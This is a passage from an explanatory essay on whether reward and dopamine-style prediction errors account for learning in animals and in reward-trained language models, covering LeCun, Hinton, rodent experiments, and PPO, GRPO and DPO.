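| RL | A single reward, once in a while | A few bits, for some samples |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
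| Unsupervised | Any part of its input, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits |

For many rewards, even "a few bits" is generous. If a reward is all or nothing and comes with probability p, each attempt provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A reward that only signals success or failure provides an average of 1 bit per attempt if the learner succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in 100 attempts. A certain reward provides no information, just as fully predicted juice produces no TD error.

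However, a large amount of information isn't always useful. Most of the detail in a video of a street, such as the movement of leaves, doesn't help anyone cross it. LeCun warns in his slides that the millions of bits are "unreliable". A reward provides very little information, but it is about something that matters to the learner, such as whether a berry was good to eat.

LeCun wasn't arguing against RL. The abstract of his 2016 talk, *Predictive Learning*, calls predictive models a necessary part of model-based planning and RL.

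The robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel answered LeCun's cake analogy with a cherry cake. In *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, Peng (2019) explains that Abbeel described a technique that gets a reward from any experience by treating whatever happened as the goal. For example, if a robot pushes a puck to the wrong place, the push counts as a success at reaching that place. This gives the robot many more rewards, but the extra information comes from seeing where the puck went, so the technique partly supports LeCun's point.

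### Forty thousand synapses a second

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation, reached a similar conclusion from the size of the brain. In answers to Reddit users, reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (Hinton, 2016), he estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that people live for about 10⁹ seconds. If experience has to set the strength of every synapse, the brain must set

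10¹⁴ / 10⁹ = 10⁵ synapses per second.

But 10⁹ seconds is only about 32 years. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, which reduces the rate to 40,000 synapses per second. Hinton argued that only the senses, including the sense of the body's own position, could provide so many constraints, so the brain must do a lot of unsupervised learning.

Reward falls far short of this even on generous assumptions. Suppose a person got a reward every second for 80 years and could distinguish 1,000 equally likely sizes. Each reward would provide about 10 bits, for a lifetime total of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or one bit for every 4,000 synapses.

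A teacher's labels have the same problem. In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, Hinton (2006) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Naming one of ten digits provides at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, while each image has 784 pixels. He therefore first trained the network on the images alone, then used the labels to make small adjustments. It misread about 1.12 percent of new digits, compared with 1.6 percent for the best published network trained by backpropagation alone.

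### Does every synapse need its own lesson?

Hinton's calculation assumes that experience must set each synapse separately. If synapses change together in groups, or if many different strengths would work equally well, the brain has much less to learn. With one independent setting for every 100 synapses, the required rate falls from 40,000 per second to 400. With one for every 10,000, it falls to 4, which frequent rewards might nearly supply.

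Hinton's later remarks suggest that a network can learn without enough information to set every connection. In an interview for AIhub, he treated each eye fixation as a training example and estimated that a person has about 10 billion of them in a lifetime. That leaves at least 10,000 synapses per example. He said a network for recognizing handwritten digits with the same ratio would have around half a billion adjustable connections, and that "if you train a network like that, it works". The usual training set has 60,000 images, so the labels provide at most about 200,000 bits, or one bit for every 2,500 connections.

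Recognising digits is an easy task, though, and doesn't need half a billion connections. A better calculation would measure how much a person knows instead of counting synapses. Reward would probably still fall short, because people know thousands of faces, words and places in detail, and a series of good and bad outcomes would teach those details very slowly.

The calculation also assumes that learning consists of changing synapses. The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan questioned this assumption, saying that "we have precious little idea how learning is actually taking place" in the brain (quoted in KDnuggets, *Geoff Hinton AMA*, 2014).

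Evolution could set up part of the brain before birth. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it has less than one bit for every 16,000 synapses. That is too little to list the strength of each synapse, but the genome can provide rules for wiring the brain and for learning. Hinton bets in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005) that evolution's main contribution was a learning algorithm. He points out that natural selection has the same limitation as RL, because fitness is also a single number.

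### One reward, many errors

Silver and colleagues have two replies to the worry that reward carries too little information. One is that learned values provide "rich secondary signals" between rewards. Patel gave the example of someone who starts a company and gets one large payment after ten years. Sutton answered that any progress raises the founder's estimate of eventual success, and this increase rewards the steps that led to it. Ten years is about 300 million seconds, so a brain that computed one TD error per second could make 300 million corrections before the payment arrived.

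But those errors depend on values the learner has already learned. The light in the worked example, for instance, produced no error on the first trial. TD learning lets a learner use what it learned from past rewards at many more moments, but the learner can't find out what is valuable this way before any reward has come. Each error is also a single number, so even ten errors per second, at 10 bits each, would provide only 100 bits per second.

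One number can still change many synapses by different amounts, if each synapse changes in proportion to its own recent activity. But useful and irrelevant activity often happen together, so it takes many trials to separate them. Learning by random changes to a network's connections is also inefficient. In a 2006 paper, Hinton calculates that backpropagation, which works out how each connection contributed to the error, is more efficient by a factor equal to the number of connections.

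RL programs can use backpropagation too, but it isn't clear that brains can. In the slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton lists some obvious obstacles. For example, neurons send brief spikes instead of precise numbers, and they don't have matching connections in both directions. He suggests ways around these obstacles, but in the Reddit session he saw only "a small chance" that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does backpropagation through many layers.

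They also reply, more convincingly, that besides learning from reward, an agent can learn by predicting its observations and by watching others. When Patel asked how many bits per second a person picks up, Sutton answered, "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." The agent he described has a policy, values, a perception component that works out the agent's current situation, and a model of what happens after each action. It learns the model mostly from its sensations.

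Sutton called reward "a small, crucial part" of what the model has to include. So he agrees with LeCun that most of the information comes from sources other than reward, although he still describes the whole agent as an RL agent.

This matters for the validation argument because the match between dopamine and TD learning is much weaker evidence about how the brain learns to perceive or model the world, and Sutton expects most of the information to go into that learning. The experiments by Sharpe and colleagues are a partial exception, since dopamine bursts helped their rats learn which events followed which.

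### Dividing the work between brain areas

If reward can't teach everything, different parts of the brain may learn in different ways. Kenji Doya proposed such a division in 1999, in *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?*

| Brain area | Kind of learning | What guides it |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | Unsupervised | Patterns in the input itself |
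| Basal ganglia, which include the striatum | RL | Reward signals carried by dopamine |
| Cerebellum, at the back of the brain | Supervised | Error signals carried by climbing fibres, a type of nerve fibre |

Doya based this on the areas' wiring, recordings from their neurons, and computer models of each kind of learning. The dopamine recordings are the main evidence for the second row. If he is right, the recordings show how one group of brain regions learns, and the cortex, which handles much of perception and language, mostly learns in another way.

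Later work complicates this division. Doya's scheme assigns the basal ganglia to RL, but the action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum don't depend on reward. Wang and colleagues' theory gives dopamine a large role in training the prefrontal cortex, where the scheme implies unsupervised learning. Both still fit a weaker version of the scheme, in which each area relies mainly on one kind of learning but also uses others.

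Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed a more flexible scheme in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016). They suggested that the brain learns by reducing many cost functions, which measure how badly it is doing at something. Reward would be one source of costs among many, and the cost functions would differ between brain areas and change with age. For example, an inborn tendency to notice things that set other things in motion could help a baby learn to recognise hands, and watching hands could then help it learn where other people are looking.

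Marblestone and his colleagues present this as a set of hypotheses. They support it partly with the success of artificial neural networks that learn by reducing a cost, and partly with evidence that brain areas differ in structure. Critics can question whether neurons can work out which changes would reduce a cost, the same problem Hinton has with backpropagation. Like the "Reward is enough" hypothesis, the theory is hard to disprove unless someone specifies the costs beforehand.

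Hinton, by contrast, says it is worth betting on a single general learning procedure, because the cortex looks much the same everywhere and other parts can take over the work of those lost to early damage. Both views could be right if every area of the cortex uses the same procedure to learn different things.

### Animals or ghosts?

In 2025, Sutton and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy disagreed about whether AI developers should take animals as their guide. Sutton told Patel that language models are "about mimicking people", while animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens. When Patel objected that children imitate adults, Sutton answered that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without examples to copy, and that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature".

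In the essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) and then in his own interview with Patel, Karpathy replied that animals don't learn from scratch either. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026), he pointed out that zebras can walk as soon as they are born, and that this isn't reinforcement learning. He wasn't sure that a single algorithm could learn everything, and added, "that's certainly not what animals do, because animals have this outer loop of evolution".

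The zebra, like the newborn gazelle in *Reward is enough*, shows that evolution can provide a complex skill before any learning. But human babies take about a year to walk, and nobody is born knowing how to read. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, assuming two per second, which gives it far more chances to learn than evolution has in one generation. Karpathy is probably right that animals are poor evidence for learning everything from scratch, but inborn walking doesn't explain how people learn the skills they aren't born with.

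Karpathy also thinks that reward contributes little to animal intelligence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* paraphrases him as saying that animals use RL only for tasks that don't involve intelligence. If he is right, premise 5 of the validation argument is false, and dopamine is a poor reason to expect general intelligence from RL. This claim is much bigger than the one about zebras, and it needs evidence about how animals learn difficult tasks.

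Karpathy distinguishes today's AI systems from animals. The essay, as Hua quotes it in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, describes language-model research as "summoning ghosts" and suggests that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds. Language models learn by imitating human-written text, without a body or an evolutionary history. Karpathy doesn't think RL is an efficient way to improve them. In the interview, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast page, he compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a model may work for minutes and then get a single result that training applies to every step.

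Patel tried to narrow the gap between the two sides by saying, in a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that imitation learning is "just short horizon RL", with an episode one token long. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. But the text shows the model which token was correct, while a reward would only score the token it chose. With 50,000 possible tokens, the correct one can provide up to about 16 bits of information, while a mark of right or wrong can provide at most 1.

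A squirrel has no text to show it the correct answer, so it has to learn about nuts, branches and rivals through its own senses. In his answer to Patel, Sutton allows that the squirrel could learn a lot of this without reward, by noticing which events follow which.

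## What do brains learn without reward?

Psychologists had evidence that animals learn without reward long before anyone recorded from dopamine neurons. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats run through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and made fewer wrong turns over time. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days and did about as badly as the second. These rats found food on the eleventh day, and by the next day they made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food from the start.

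Basic TD learning can't explain such a sudden improvement. It passes value back by one step per run, so in a maze with ten junctions, food at the end would take about ten runs to affect the first turn. The rats had apparently learned the layout while exploring but had no reason to use it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning. Getting out of the maze may have been a reward in itself, which might explain why the second group improved a little, but not why the third group improved so suddenly.

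### Pictures without water

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, looked for similar learning inside the brain. Their mice ran through virtual corridors with textures such as leaves or circles on the walls. One group was thirsty and could get water in one of two corridors. Another group ran through the same corridors for about as long, but these mice weren't thirsty and got no water. The researchers recorded from roughly 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex and measured how differently each neuron responded to the two corridors:

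d′ = (mean response in corridor 1 − mean response in corridor 2) / average standard deviation

For example, a neuron with a mean response of 5 to leaves and 4 to circles, and a standard deviation of 2 in both corridors, has a d′ of 0.5. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

After about two weeks of training, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which are nearer the middle of the brain. The change was similar in the four mice that got water and the nine that didn't. Three mice that had seen only striped walls didn't show it, so running through virtual corridors wasn't enough to cause it. Earlier studies had usually attributed such changes to learning a task, because the changes accompanied better performance. These results suggest that many of those changes would have happened without learning the task.

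The researchers also tested a harder distinction by adding a second leaf pattern that never led to water. The thirsty mice licked for water at the new pattern at first and then learned to stop, while their neurons came to distinguish the two leaf patterns better. The unrewarded mice's neurons also came to distinguish them better, although neither pattern had ever led to water for those mice.

One change did depend on reward. In mice that got water, but not in the others, some neurons in the anterior visual areas became active in the rewarded corridor before the water came and fell quiet when it arrived. This signal resembles value in the TD model more than the TD error.

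Zhong and colleagues then tested whether exposure helps mice learn. Eleven mice spent ten days running past the textures without reward, seven ran past stripes, and five had no such exposure. All the mice then trained for five days with water in one corridor. On the first day when they had to lick for the water, only the mice that had already seen the textures could tell the corridors apart. By the fifth day all three groups did well, so exposure made learning faster but wasn't necessary.

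*Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* reports a similar effect with sounds. Mice learned to sort sounds faster if they also heard them passively, either before training or between training sessions. Neural networks that learned from the statistics of the sounds during passive exposure matched the mice's behaviour best.

These experiments show that mice can learn to distinguish images and sounds without a reward for doing so. They don't show that the mice learned by predicting their input, and Zhong and colleagues leave connecting their results to particular theories for later work. The experiments also didn't test whether dopamine contributed. It may have, because some dopamine neurons respond to new sights and sounds that have no value.

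### Linking two neutral cues

In sensory preconditioning, a rat hears a tone followed by a light several times, with no reward. Later, the light comes before food. When the rat then hears the tone alone, it looks for food, although food has never followed the tone. It must have learned that the tone leads to the light before either had any value. *Preconditioned cues have no value* explains that researchers like this procedure because the rat's behaviour depends on a map of what leads to what, not on a value stored with the tone.

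In 2017, Melissa Sharpe and others in Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse tested whether dopamine helps form the link. They combined sensory preconditioning with Kamin's blocking effect. Rats first learned that cue A came before cue X. The researchers then presented A together with a new cue, followed by X. Since A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about the new cue. On some of these trials, they activated the rats' dopamine neurons with light.

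| Cues before X | Activation of dopamine neurons | How often rats later looked for food at the last cue in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | For 2 seconds, as X began | Often |
| A and D | 2 to 3 minutes after X | Rarely |
| E and F | None | Often |

The rats didn't get food after X until the next stage, and the researchers then tested C, D and F separately. The table shows the results for 18 rats whose dopamine neurons responded to the light. In 19 control rats, whose neurons didn't, C had no more effect than D. A burst at the right moment had therefore overcome blocking, as in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment, but this time there was no reward to learn about.

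The burst might have acted as a reward and given C some value of its own. To check this, the researchers made five of the rats ill right after they ate the food pellets, and another five ill with about six hours between eating and illness. The first five later looked for food less often when they heard or saw C. If C had simply gained value from the burst, a dislike of the pellets shouldn't have made a difference. The rats seem to have expected those particular pellets, though ten rats is a small sample.

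A second experiment tested whether dopamine normally contributes to this learning. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons between one neutral cue and the next, rats later responded less to the first cue than to a comparison cue. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021) reports that drugs blocking either of two types of dopamine receptor also weakened links between neutral cues. That study tested rats with a mild shock instead of food, so the effect isn't limited to links that later help an animal find food.

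The artificial dopamine bursts lasted longer than the usual peak of a natural response, and neutral cues normally cause a weaker response than surprising rewards do. The first experiment therefore shows what dopamine can do, but the suppression and drug experiments are better evidence of what it ordinarily does. Of those two, the suppression experiment is more specific, because a drug that acts throughout the brain can impair learning in many ways.

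### The same value in a different flavour

Langdon (2018) uses vanilla and chocolate milk to show how a reward can be surprising without being better or worse than expected. If a rat likes both equally and gets chocolate when it expected vanilla, it was wrong about the flavour but right about the value. In standard TD learning the reward prediction error is zero, so the dopamine neurons shouldn't respond.

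Dopamine neurons in rats fired more when only the flavour of a drink changed, according to recordings that Yuji Takahashi and others in Schoenbaum's laboratory published in 2017. The neurons also reacted in the usual way when the rats got more or less of a drink than they expected. In *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations* (2018), James Howard and Thorsten Kahnt report similar signals from brain scans of people. The scans cover a region that contains dopamine neurons but can't record from the neurons themselves.

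Knowing the flavour matters when an animal's needs or tastes change. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* points out that an animal must know which outcome to expect in order to adjust its predictions to that outcome's current value. Someone who remembers that a restaurant is good, but not that it serves only fish, may still go there after giving up fish.

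### Errors about everything

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018), in *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error*, proposed that dopamine reports errors in predictions about what an animal will sense as well as how much reward it will get. The learner makes a separate prediction for each feature of the world and corrects it with its own TD error. For the taste of vanilla, the error is:

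δ(vanilla) = vanilla + γP(next) − P(now)

Here "vanilla" is 1 if the rat tastes vanilla at this step and 0 if it doesn't. P is the learner's prediction of how much vanilla is still to come, with later tastes counting for less. The formula is the ordinary TD error with a taste in place of the reward. If reward is one of the features, its error is the reward prediction error, so the older theory is a special case.

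Suppose a rat expects vanilla milk and gets chocolate milk worth just as much:

| Feature | Predicted | Received | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vanilla | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Chocolate | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Gardner and colleagues provisionally treat the recorded dopamine signal as the sum of all the errors, because nobody knows which neurons would report which features. In this example the sum is zero, so the neurons would seem to respond only if positive errors changed their firing more than negative ones. That is plausible, since a neuron's firing rate can't drop below zero, but the theory needs this extra assumption to explain a burst when the flavour changes.

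Researchers call a set of such predictions a successor representation. It falls between model-free and model-based learning. To calculate a cue's value, the learner multiplies each predicted feature by its current worth and adds the results. If a cue predicts 0.9 of a portion of vanilla and vanilla is worth 1, the cue's value is 0.9. If vanilla later makes the rat ill and its worth falls to −1, the cue's value immediately becomes −0.9. A model-free learner would keep the stored value of 0.9 until it met the cue and the vanilla together again.

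The theory also explains Sharpe's blocking experiment, because an artificial burst raises the error about X above zero, so C becomes linked to X. In another experiment that supports the theory, rats would normally have learned about a new cue from a change of flavour, but they didn't when the researchers suppressed their dopamine neurons at the moment of the change.

The test with the nauseating pellets is harder for the theory to explain. The rats learned that C led to X before X had anything to do with food, so C's predictions didn't include the pellets. A successor representation by itself can't add them later, because it stores what followed C at the time and not the separate steps. The brain might add them by replaying past events while the animal rests. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* suggests using replay to update these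 predictions, but considers replay alone an unrealistic explanation for all flexible behaviour.

### Can value explain these responses?

Defenders of the original theory can accept that the brain has a model of what leads to what and still say that dopamine signals only errors in predicting value. Schultz's 2019 review, *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, describes dopamine neurons responding to a preconditioned cue that had never come before a reward. On his reading, the neurons still signal an error in predicting reward, but the brain uses its model to infer part of that prediction from the cue's link to another cue that was paired with reward.

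Gershman (2017) offered another account a year before he co-wrote the broader theory. In his model, the learner also tracks how uncertain it is about each value and which values are likely to change together. After a tone and a light have occurred together, learning that the light leads to food also raises the value of the tone, so the learner doesn't need a separate prediction error for each sight and sound.

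A change of flavour could also affect value. If animals treat anything unexpected as worth investigating, the chocolate milk would be slightly better than predicted because it was a surprise. But if the neurons signalled only this added value, they would respond in much the same way to any equally surprising change. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, argue that the pattern of activity across a group of dopamine neurons carries information about what the error was.

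These value-based accounts best explain recordings made after a cue has become linked to reward. They have more trouble explaining how dopamine can help form a link before there is any reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* used an odd feature of preconditioning to test this. Rats that experience two neutral cues together 48 times, instead of the usual 12, respond less to the first cue in the later test. More dopamine bursts brought on this decline sooner, as expected if the bursts strengthen the link between the cues. If the bursts added value, the rats should have responded more.

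Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, review experiments on rats and people and conclude that dopamine carries much richer information than a single value. They worked on many of these experiments, so work from other laboratories, such as Roughley's, is especially useful. The evidence that dopamine can help animals learn about neutral events is fairly strong. It is much less certain that dopamine does so through a separate error for each feature, as Gardner and colleagues propose.

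If they are right, dopamine matters more for intelligence than Schultz's early recordings suggested, and reward matters less. Dopamine activity would still match TD learning, because predictions about vanilla pass back from one moment to the previous one just as predictions about reward do. But the match would be with a general method of prediction, not with learning from reward in particular.

### Learning from reward without dopamine

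Animals can also learn from reward with little or no dopamine. In *Reward without Dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) counted the licks of mice that couldn't make dopamine and found that they preferred a sugar solution, so a mouse doesn't need dopamine to tell that something sweet is better than water.

Learning is harder to test, because these mice barely move without treatment. In 2005, Siobhan Robinson, Richard Palmiter and colleagues gave them caffeine, which makes them active without restoring their dopamine. The mice explored a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. On a later day, the researchers gave them L-dopa, a drug the body turns into dopamine, and the mice went to the correct arm. During the earlier sessions, when they had no dopamine, they must have learned where the food was. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that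 the brain doesn't need dopamine for this kind of reward learning.

As in Tolman and Honzik's maze, the animals' behaviour did not reflect what they knew. According to *Dopamine in the Brain*, Robinson concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them. In *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice*, Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter (2005) found that mice lacking dopamine could also learn to prefer a place where they had received morphine.

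In a 2006 review, Roy Wise accepted that dopamine-deficient mice can learn some tasks for food, but argued that in ordinary animals dopamine has a central role in making them repeat whatever brought them food. Both claims could be right, because a brain that develops without dopamine may come to rely more on other ways of learning, and finding food in one arm of a maze is a simple task.

### Can anyone put a number on it?

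For people, the most important case is probably language. Researchers can partly predict activity in human language areas from the internal activity of language models, which makes it plausible that those areas learn by prediction, as the models mostly do. But two systems that learned in different ways can end up with similar descriptions of language, because both have to deal with the same grammar and meanings. Nobody can repeat Zhong and colleagues' comparison of mice that got water with mice that didn't, because the equivalent for language would be raising a group of children whom no one ever smiles at or answers when they speak.

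What animals learn without reward varies between brain regions and behaviours. The medial visual areas of a mouse learn to distinguish textures without reward, but a signal that predicts water develops only in mice that get water. A rat can learn a maze's layout without food but takes the shortest route only if there is a reward at the end. The best evidence that learning depends on a reward signal comes from the striatum and from behaviour such as approaching a cue or repeating a rewarded choice, though even there some dopamine signals are unaffected by reward.

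These results can't be combined into a single percentage, because the two kinds of learning depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mice choose the right corridor 50 percent of the time by guessing. After ten days of exposure alone, they still choose correctly 50 percent of the time, because they don't know which corridor has water. One day of rewarded training alone takes them to 55 percent, and exposure followed by the same training takes them to 80 percent. Exposure alone adds nothing and training alone adds 5 points, but together they add 30. There is no correct way to divide the other 25 points between the two, because they come from the combination.

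The percentage would also depend on when someone measured it. In Zhong and colleagues' mice, exposure made a large difference on the first day of active training, but the other groups had largely caught up by the fifth. LeCun's cake analogy doesn't give the percentage either, because the amount of information in each kind of learning doesn't show how much of an animal's ability comes from it.

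## Do today's reward-trained AI systems learn from a signal like dopamine's?

After a language model has learned to predict text, many developers train it further on scores for its answers. People call these systems reward-driven because of that later stage, so any counterpart to the dopamine signal should be there.

### The policy-gradient update

Most large-scale RL for language models uses policy gradients, according to *VICT* (2026), a paper on training AI agents. The policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. After the network acts, each parameter changes by

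η × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log P(action taken)

As before, η is the learning rate. The gradient measures how much the log-probability of the action would rise if the parameter rose slightly, so its sign shows which way to move the parameter to make the action more likely. The difference between reward and baseline determines whether the parameter moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

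Suppose one parameter, the log of the odds, controls a choice between two answers, and the model picks an answer that had a 20 percent chance. The gradient is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a baseline of 0.2 and η of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the parameter by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the answer's probability to about 26 percent. A reward of 0 lowers the parameter by 0.08 and the probability to about 19 percent.

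The baseline is usually an estimate of the expected reward, which makes (reward − baseline) a reward prediction error, but the baseline is optional. If every answer scores either 100 or 101, then without a baseline, every answer the model tries gets a big push upwards, and the better answers gain on the worse ones only because their push is slightly bigger. With a baseline of 100.5, the worse answers get a push downwards. The updates point in the same direction on average in both cases, but the baseline makes them much less noisy. A policy-gradient learner can therefore learn without prediction errors, though more slowly, while a TD learner learns its values only from them.

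The reward in this formula is a number in the training program that scales the update. It doesn't have to appear in the model's input. A developer could add it there, and a coding agent's input may include test results that also determine its reward, but the update works the same way without either.

### PPO: a critic that watches every token

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the method most like the standard account of dopamine. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI, introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO limits how far one round of training can shift the policy, and it normally uses a learned critic. In a language model, the critic predicts the final reward from each point in an unfinished answer, which gives a TD error at every token.

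PPO then gives each token credit for its own TD error plus a share of the later ones. A setting called λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, controls how quickly that share shrinks. Here is an invented three-line solution to a maths problem, with γ = 1:

| Line | Value before | Value after, or reward | TD error | Credit if λ = 0 | Credit if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
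| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Third, with the correct answer | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

With λ = 0, the model learns to avoid the second line because the critic estimated that it made success less likely. With λ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, and each line's credit is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before that line, which serves only as a baseline.

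*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compares these settings on maths problems. PPO with λ at 0.95, a common default, did considerably worse than a method with no critic. With λ at 1, it did nearly as well. The likely reason is that, at 0.95, the weight on the final error shrinks quickly over a long answer. A token 100 places before the end gets 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, of that error, so its credit depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates. According to the report, accurate estimates are hard to make because a model that reasons at length may later revise or contradict what it has written. In this one test, on a fairly small model, PPO worked best at the setting least like TD learning.

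### GRPO: comparing an answer with its siblings

The method without a critic is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A critic is typically about as large as the model it trains, so dropping it saves a lot of memory and computation. The model instead answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

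advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Using the sample standard deviation instead gives 1.5 and −0.5.) In the basic version, every token in the correct answer gets the same 1.73, including any in steps that didn't help reach the answer.

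If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, because success would have been closer to the model's usual result. If all four are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, except through a separate term that keeps it close to an earlier version of itself. Similarly, a trained monkey's dopamine neurons don't respond to juice that is fully predicted.

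The monkey, though, had learned from past trials what to expect. GRPO learns no such prediction. It waits until the answers are finished and then calculates its baseline by averaging their rewards. An experimenter using this method would have to run the monkey through the same trial four times from exactly the same starting state, average the juice, and only then calculate how surprising each drop had been, so there would be no prediction error when the light came on.

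In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with 16 answers per question to train a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Fixed rules rewarded correct final answers and the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on a US mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

### Direct preference optimisation: no reward during training

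In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) went further and removed the reward signal from training. People choose the better of two answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. During training, the model doesn't generate new answers or receive scores.

DPO still learns from errors. It uses the model's probabilities, compared with those of a reference model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The pair gets a weight of 0.12 in training if the probabilities imply an 88 percent chance of the choice people made, and 0.88 if they imply only a 12 percent chance. Without this weighting, the model's text could become incoherent. The procedure is ordinary supervised learning, but under certain assumptions about human preferences it has the same ideal solution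 as training on an explicit reward.

| Signal | What the learner compares the outcome with | Errors before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine, on the standard theory | Values learned from past rewards | Yes |
| PPO | The critic's learned values | Yes, but they cancel if λ and γ are 1 |
| GRPO | The average score of answers to the same question | No |
| DPO | The model's own prediction of which answer people preferred | No |

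### How close is the comparison?

PPO and GRPO resemble dopamine-driven learning most in how one number can change many connections. A policy-gradient update multiplies each parameter's own gradient by the same number, much as one dopamine burst could change many synapses by different amounts. But the network's gradients come from backpropagation, which brains may not be able to do.

The timing of the two signals is very different. Schultz's monkeys had a dopamine response as soon as the food box opened, before they got the food. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could eventually write up to 65,536 tokens before it received a score. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that spreading one final score over more decisions doesn't show which of them mattered.

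Animals keep learning from reward all their lives, while developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. A released model can still adapt during a conversation, but only its internal activity changes, as in the trained network in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

The largest difference may be what the learner already knows. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million scored answers (10,400 steps of 512), but its base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, or about 2.8 million tokens per scored answer. RL needs this head start because it can only strengthen correct answers that the model sometimes gives. If each attempt has a 15.6 percent chance of success, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer 93 percent of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, that falls to 0.16 percent. Animals also get a head start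 from evolution and from what they learn without reward, but they don't learn from trillions of words written by others.

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), a study of brain scans, also suggests that reward alone is a poor model of how people learn language. A network that learned grammar by both policy gradient and prediction reproduced the patterns of activity in human brains, but one that learned only by policy gradient didn't. This match can't prove that the brain learned the same way, but it agrees with the other evidence that reward accounts for only part of learning.

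### "Dopamine neurons" in a language model

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report finding "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" inside language models. A neuron here is one number in the model's internal activity. Using small networks trained to read this activity, they could predict whether the model would get a problem right from fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer. The "dopamine neurons" tracked how each paragraph of a solution changed the chance of success.

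When the researchers switched off the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single layer, accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent across the four layers they tested. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Recall of facts, which they tested in only one layer, changed little. The researchers call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that are unusually active in general, and switching those off could reduce accuracy for other reasons.

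Even if the finding holds up, the name "dopamine neurons" is misleading in one respect. Stimulating a rat's dopamine neurons changes what the rat learns. The model's "dopamine neurons" carry information about how a solution is going, but the training program doesn't use them to change the model's parameters. The researchers also trained the probes on TD errors they had calculated, so the experiment shows that the model contains information about TD errors, but not that it learned by TD.

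### Which methods are laboratories using?

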